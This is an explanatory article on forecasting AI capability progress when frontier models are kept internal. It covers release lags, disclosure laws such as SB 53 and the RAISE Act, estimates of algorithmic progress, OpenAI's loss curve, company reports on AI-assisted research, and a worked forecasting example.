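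The capability gap between internal and released models could also grow even if the release delay stayed the same. If a company began to improve its models twice as fast and still released each one after two months, its internal models would be about twice as far ahead. Safety work may also lengthen the delay. OpenAI said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and a company may withhold a model even when it wants to sell it, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

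### What the law makes visible

Governments have started to require information about internal models, but most of it goes to officials.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Do they cover internal use? | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Yes, for the frontier models of large developers | Each developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model at release |
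| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Yes, on lines similar to California's | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 | Partly, for models on their way to the market | Summaries, when they help to assess or reduce risks |

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the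 model available to others, so it would never have to publish one for a model it shelved.

The law applies to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models of 2026 had taken fewer. A company may not have to report on its internal use of a model below the threshold, however capable the model is. Anthropic publishes risk reports anyway, but another company might not.

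Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

The EU's code helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers smaller models. But its duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and would mostly not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Signatories assess risks during development and send a detailed report to the EU's AI Office when they release a model.

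None of these rules requires a company to publish an unreleased model's capability scores, so Anthropic could have kept Kaplan's charts private. From January 2027, California must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the safety incidents reported to it. The summary could include an incident involving an internal model, but readers might not be able to tell which company had the model or how capable it was.

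## Tracking and forecasting progress from a partial record

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a trend through released models, because outsiders can test those. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning. If the recent trend continues, the best score will reach 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model released then.

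The best internal models are somewhere above this line. How much that changes a forecast depends mainly on whether their lead is growing, shrinking or constant.

### How a lead distorts the trend

Let *C*(*t*) be the best score that exists anywhere at time *t*, and let *L* be the delay before the public sees it. The best public score is then

$$P(t)=C(t-L)$$

If the lag *L* is constant, the public curve has the right slope but reaches every level *L* months late. If scores rise 14 points a year and *L* is six months, the public curve stays 7 points below the actual frontier.

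A changing lead also alters the slope. If *L*′ is the number of months the lead gains each month, then

$$\text{visible slope}=\text{true slope}\times(1-L')$$

Suppose the lead grows from three months to nine over two years. It gains six months in 24, so *L*′ is 0.25, and the public sees only three-quarters of the true rate. A true rate of about 18.7 points a year would look like 14. An outsider would see the same steady 14 points a year in all the cases below.

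| Lead over two years | True points per year | Points hidden at the start | Points hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months throughout | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Grows from three months to nine | 18.7 | 4.7 | 14 |
| Shrinks from nine months to three | 11.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

A company that starts releasing its models sooner can therefore seem to be improving them faster.

Even when the companies' lead is constant, outsiders are late to see a change in the rate of progress. If the lead is six months and progress inside the companies speeds up from 6 points a year to 14, outsiders still see the old rate for the next six months, while the hidden gap grows from 3 points to 7. They then need several more releases to tell a new trend from one unusually good model.

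Analysts have struggled to date the last such change even in hindsight. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later scores. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

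The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure did not speed up. It is based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The 14-point trend may not hold for work that is harder to grade.

To convert a gap in points into a lead in months, a forecaster has to divide it by the rate of progress on the same scale. Kaplan's charts put Anthropic's newest internal model 6.9 points above its best public one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's graph of public and unreleased Anthropic models and used a trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index. At that rate, 6.9 points is a little under three months of progress. Dividing by Epoch AI's 14 points a year would wrongly give almost six months, because the two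 indexes have different scales.

The same arithmetic can estimate how far open-weight models trail the internal frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on July 16, 2026. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, so the catch-up time was 133 days, or a little over four months. If OpenAI already had GPT-5.4 Pro three months before launch, Kimi K3 was more than seven months behind the internal frontier. If the lead was as long as GPT-4's, Kimi K3 would have been more than 11 months behind. This calculation adds the internal lead at the closed model's launch in March, which may differ from the lead when the open-weight model came out in July.

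### Estimating algorithmic progress

Forecasters also want to know how quickly methods are improving, since better methods let a company make a stronger model with the same chips. They usually measure this algorithmic progress by how fast it reduces the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's size and amount of training data. In essence, they fitted an equation of this form:

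$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{(N e^{gt})^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D e^{ht})^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *t* is the date. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset were. The constants *g* and *h* represent algorithmic progress, which makes each parameter or page of text more effective every year.

Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer needs 2.8 times less computing power after a year, with the interval giving a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times less.

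The data end in 2023, about when the leading companies stopped disclosing model sizes and training data. Anyone repeating the analysis now would have to rely mostly on open-weight models or guess the figures for closed ones.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates how much of the gains came from better data and how much from better training recipes. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times.

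If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, which means the compute required halved every 13 months. Halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, would have given a 512-fold gain. The difference doesn't prove their estimate wrong, because Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in American frontier laws.

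Some methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by a factor of four at 10<sup>25</sup>. A university group that could afford only the small run would conclude that the method was barely worth using. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, at about their current scale, and asks them to publish the results.

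Estimates can be much higher when they are based on how much less computing power newer models need to match older ones. One such estimate was that the computing power needed might be falling 60-fold a year, but the individual results behind it ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold. The result depends heavily on which older model is chosen. If its developer used computing power wastefully, a newer model can match it with far less, even if methods have hardly improved.

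Unpublished methods can bias all these estimates. If companies always kept their methods private for the same length of time, outsiders would measure the right rate of progress, but late. Since 2023, though, the leading companies have withheld more about how they train their models, so estimates from published methods are probably too low for the frontier. The problem is worse for data, which produced most of the gains Patel and Han measured, because companies disclose even less about their data than about their methods.

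Errors about computing power matter too. If outsiders think a model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train when it took 10<sup>26</sup>, they will underrate its developer's efficiency by a factor of three, or about 13 months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. Sam McCandlish has remarked that people often overestimate the computing power behind Claude.

Distillation has the opposite effect, because an analyst who counts only the new model's own training will credit its methods with ability that came from training the model it was distilled from.

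### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 let outsiders check their inferences against a company's own measurements. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, excluding one unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Getting from 0.876 to 0.76 would have taken more than five years at the old pace, but OpenAI did it in less than two.

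A shrinking internal lead can't be the main reason the recent line is steeper. It would steepen the line, because the fit uses release dates, but to make loss appear to fall seven times as fast, the lead would have had to shrink by about six months every month, or more than four years between February and November.

The change also doesn't look like the usual result of larger training runs. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of computing power reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in computing power should make the curve flatten. Either OpenAI improved its methods quickly, or it suddenly used much more computing power, or both.

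gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump fits what people already knew about the company. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then trained larger models with chips it already had. These clues were public, but gw matched them to the curve only after OpenAI had published it.

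The curve could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of test text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this. The change came in 2024, so it could distort the early part of the curve but not cause a break in 2026.

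The acceleration had not shown up in public benchmarks. Epoch AI's data, which run to September 2026, fit a straight line from late 2024 through Claude Fable 5 in June, with no break in February. By October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best released models had scored 169, about two months ahead of the line but well inside its 90% range. An outsider who saw only these scores would have had little reason to think pretraining had changed.

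The earlier years show the opposite mismatch. Benchmark scores rose quickly in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but loss improved little, as Mowshowitz points out. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from reasoning and other work after pretraining.

In a December 5 note, METR researchers proposed an explanation for why loss recently broke from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index did not. Their explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

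OpenAI published a chart of loss against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, so that outsiders could see how much of the improvement came from better methods. Rivals would probably find that information the most useful too.

A forecast of future loss depends heavily on how much of the recent fall was a one-time recovery. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the upper end of that range is:

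- less than five months away at the pace since February 2026
- about a year away at the average pace from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76
- almost three years away at the pace before 2026

If gw is right, the average pace of progress is a better guide to future progress than the recent pace. But OpenAI has an internal model with a lower loss than its released ones, so it may already have made some of the remaining progress.

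No trend in loss can continue forever, because even a perfect model could not predict every word. Nobody knows how low loss can go. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree to limits on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's post lists this uncertainty as a drawback, and they add that developers could game the measure. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. If companies agree to the limits, loss figures may become less reliable for forecasting.

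### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to produce the estimate.

Papers and benchmarks could not have shown this, because they don't record how a company divides its work. The figure is also hard to turn into a rate of progress. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or it could be smaller, if checking Claude's work takes a lot of time.

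METR had access to internal data when it reviewed Anthropic between August and October. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. In informal polls, some staff guessed that the speedup was as high as 12-fold, but METR gave those guesses little weight.

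Outsiders could have seen most of this acceleration in public scores. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the rate was about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Without Fable 5, the rate after September 2025 would be about 16 points a year, 1.3 times the rate before it, so the result depends a good deal on one model. dprkay similarly found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a smaller increase in slope, fits METR's data well.

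The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments running since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but in 2024, when AI agents could do little research. OpenAI's speedup is usually attributed to large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have had the same speedup later, in which case the overall frontier has not sped up twice. METR's estimate that AI contributed about 80% instead supports AI's help with research as the cause, but Anthropic's redactions make it hard for readers to judge between the two explanations.

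Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

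Public scores partly fit this account. Google's best model gained about 11 points a year on the ECI from March 2025 to February 2026, then at least 16 points a year up to October. Outsiders could have noticed that Google's latest result was unusually good. They couldn't have worked out whether more chips or AI researchers were responsible, and Google's own statements on this differ. The News International reported that in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains.

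Benchmarks were better at showing faster progress in finished models than at identifying its causes. They did not show OpenAI's pretraining gains at all, and those gains may affect later models more than the ones already released.

### Other indicators

Forecasters can also use evidence that companies produce for investors, customers and job applicants. Some of it appears well before the models it concerns.

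| Indicator | What it reveals | When outsiders see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | How large future training runs could be | Often a year or more before the models | Little about methods, or about how much goes to serving customers |
| Securities filings | Costs, commitments and sometimes internal use of AI | About a month after a quarter ends | The company chooses most of the technical figures |
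| Hiring | Which skills and subjects a company wants | Often months before any result | Advertisements are vague, and many jobs concern products |
| Prices | Roughly what a model costs to run | At once | Competition and profit margins also affect them |
| Tests of released models | What the public can use | Days or weeks after release | No information about internal models |
| Evaluations inside a company | Internal models and the speed of research | Weeks or months after the work | Redaction |
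| Public contests | How fast open methods improve | Usually at once | Small models and narrow goals |

Spending is the best early indicator of how much computing power a company will have. In a filing on November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. To commit that much, the company must be planning for far more computing power, but the total doesn't show what share would go to training.

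Filings can also contain figures about research. According to Infobae, Anthropic wrote in October that Claude had produced over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Such numbers are easy to misread. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa analyzed an earlier figure, an eightfold increase in code, in July 2026. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, it implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, but not necessarily eight times as productive.

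Prices appear quickly but are noisy. On November 22 and 23, overfeed.news recorded a 53% cut in the price of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and a rise of between one-third and two-thirds in the price of another. Neither change is good evidence that the cost of running a model of a given quality had changed by that much.

Outside tests measure capability more directly, and their trends tend to be more reliable than their exact scores. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. A large systematic error could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Like a constant internal lead, an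 error that affects every model equally shifts the curve without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the slope too.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore have to rely more on evaluators with internal access, whose published results are later and less complete.

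Public contests have the most complete records. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. They cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025, and the code behind each record time is public. METR has used the contest to separate what people and AI agents each contributed. The contest is a good measure of published methods for small models, but the winning methods may help much less at the scale of a frontier model.

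### Making a forecast

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know when some company will first have a model that scores 190 on Epoch AI's index, whether or not it releases the model. The forecaster could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the current lead. Known leads run from a few weeks to about seven months, and Kaplan's charts imply almost three months for Anthropic. Three months is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of one to six.
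2. Shift the dates. Extending Epoch AI's trend beyond its own projection gives a public model with a score of 190 around the end of May 2028. A three-month lead puts the internal model at the end of February, and a one-month lead puts it at the end of April.
3. Widen the interval on the fast side. If the lead is already six months and is growing by three months a year, the true rate is 18.7 points a year. The internal frontier would then be at about 179 in January 2027 and would reach 190 in late July 2027, seven months before the central estimate. A lead can't be less than zero, so it could make the internal date at most three months later than the central estimate. The ordinary uncertainty in the trend, which runs in both directions, has to be added to this.
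4. Write down what would change the estimate. If Anthropic published its charts again and the gap had grown from 6.9 points to 12 with the trend still at 29 points a year, its lead would have grown to about five months, and the July date would deserve more weight. If companies began releasing models sooner after training them, some of the apparent progress would come from a shrinking lead, and the forecaster should lower the estimate of the true rate.
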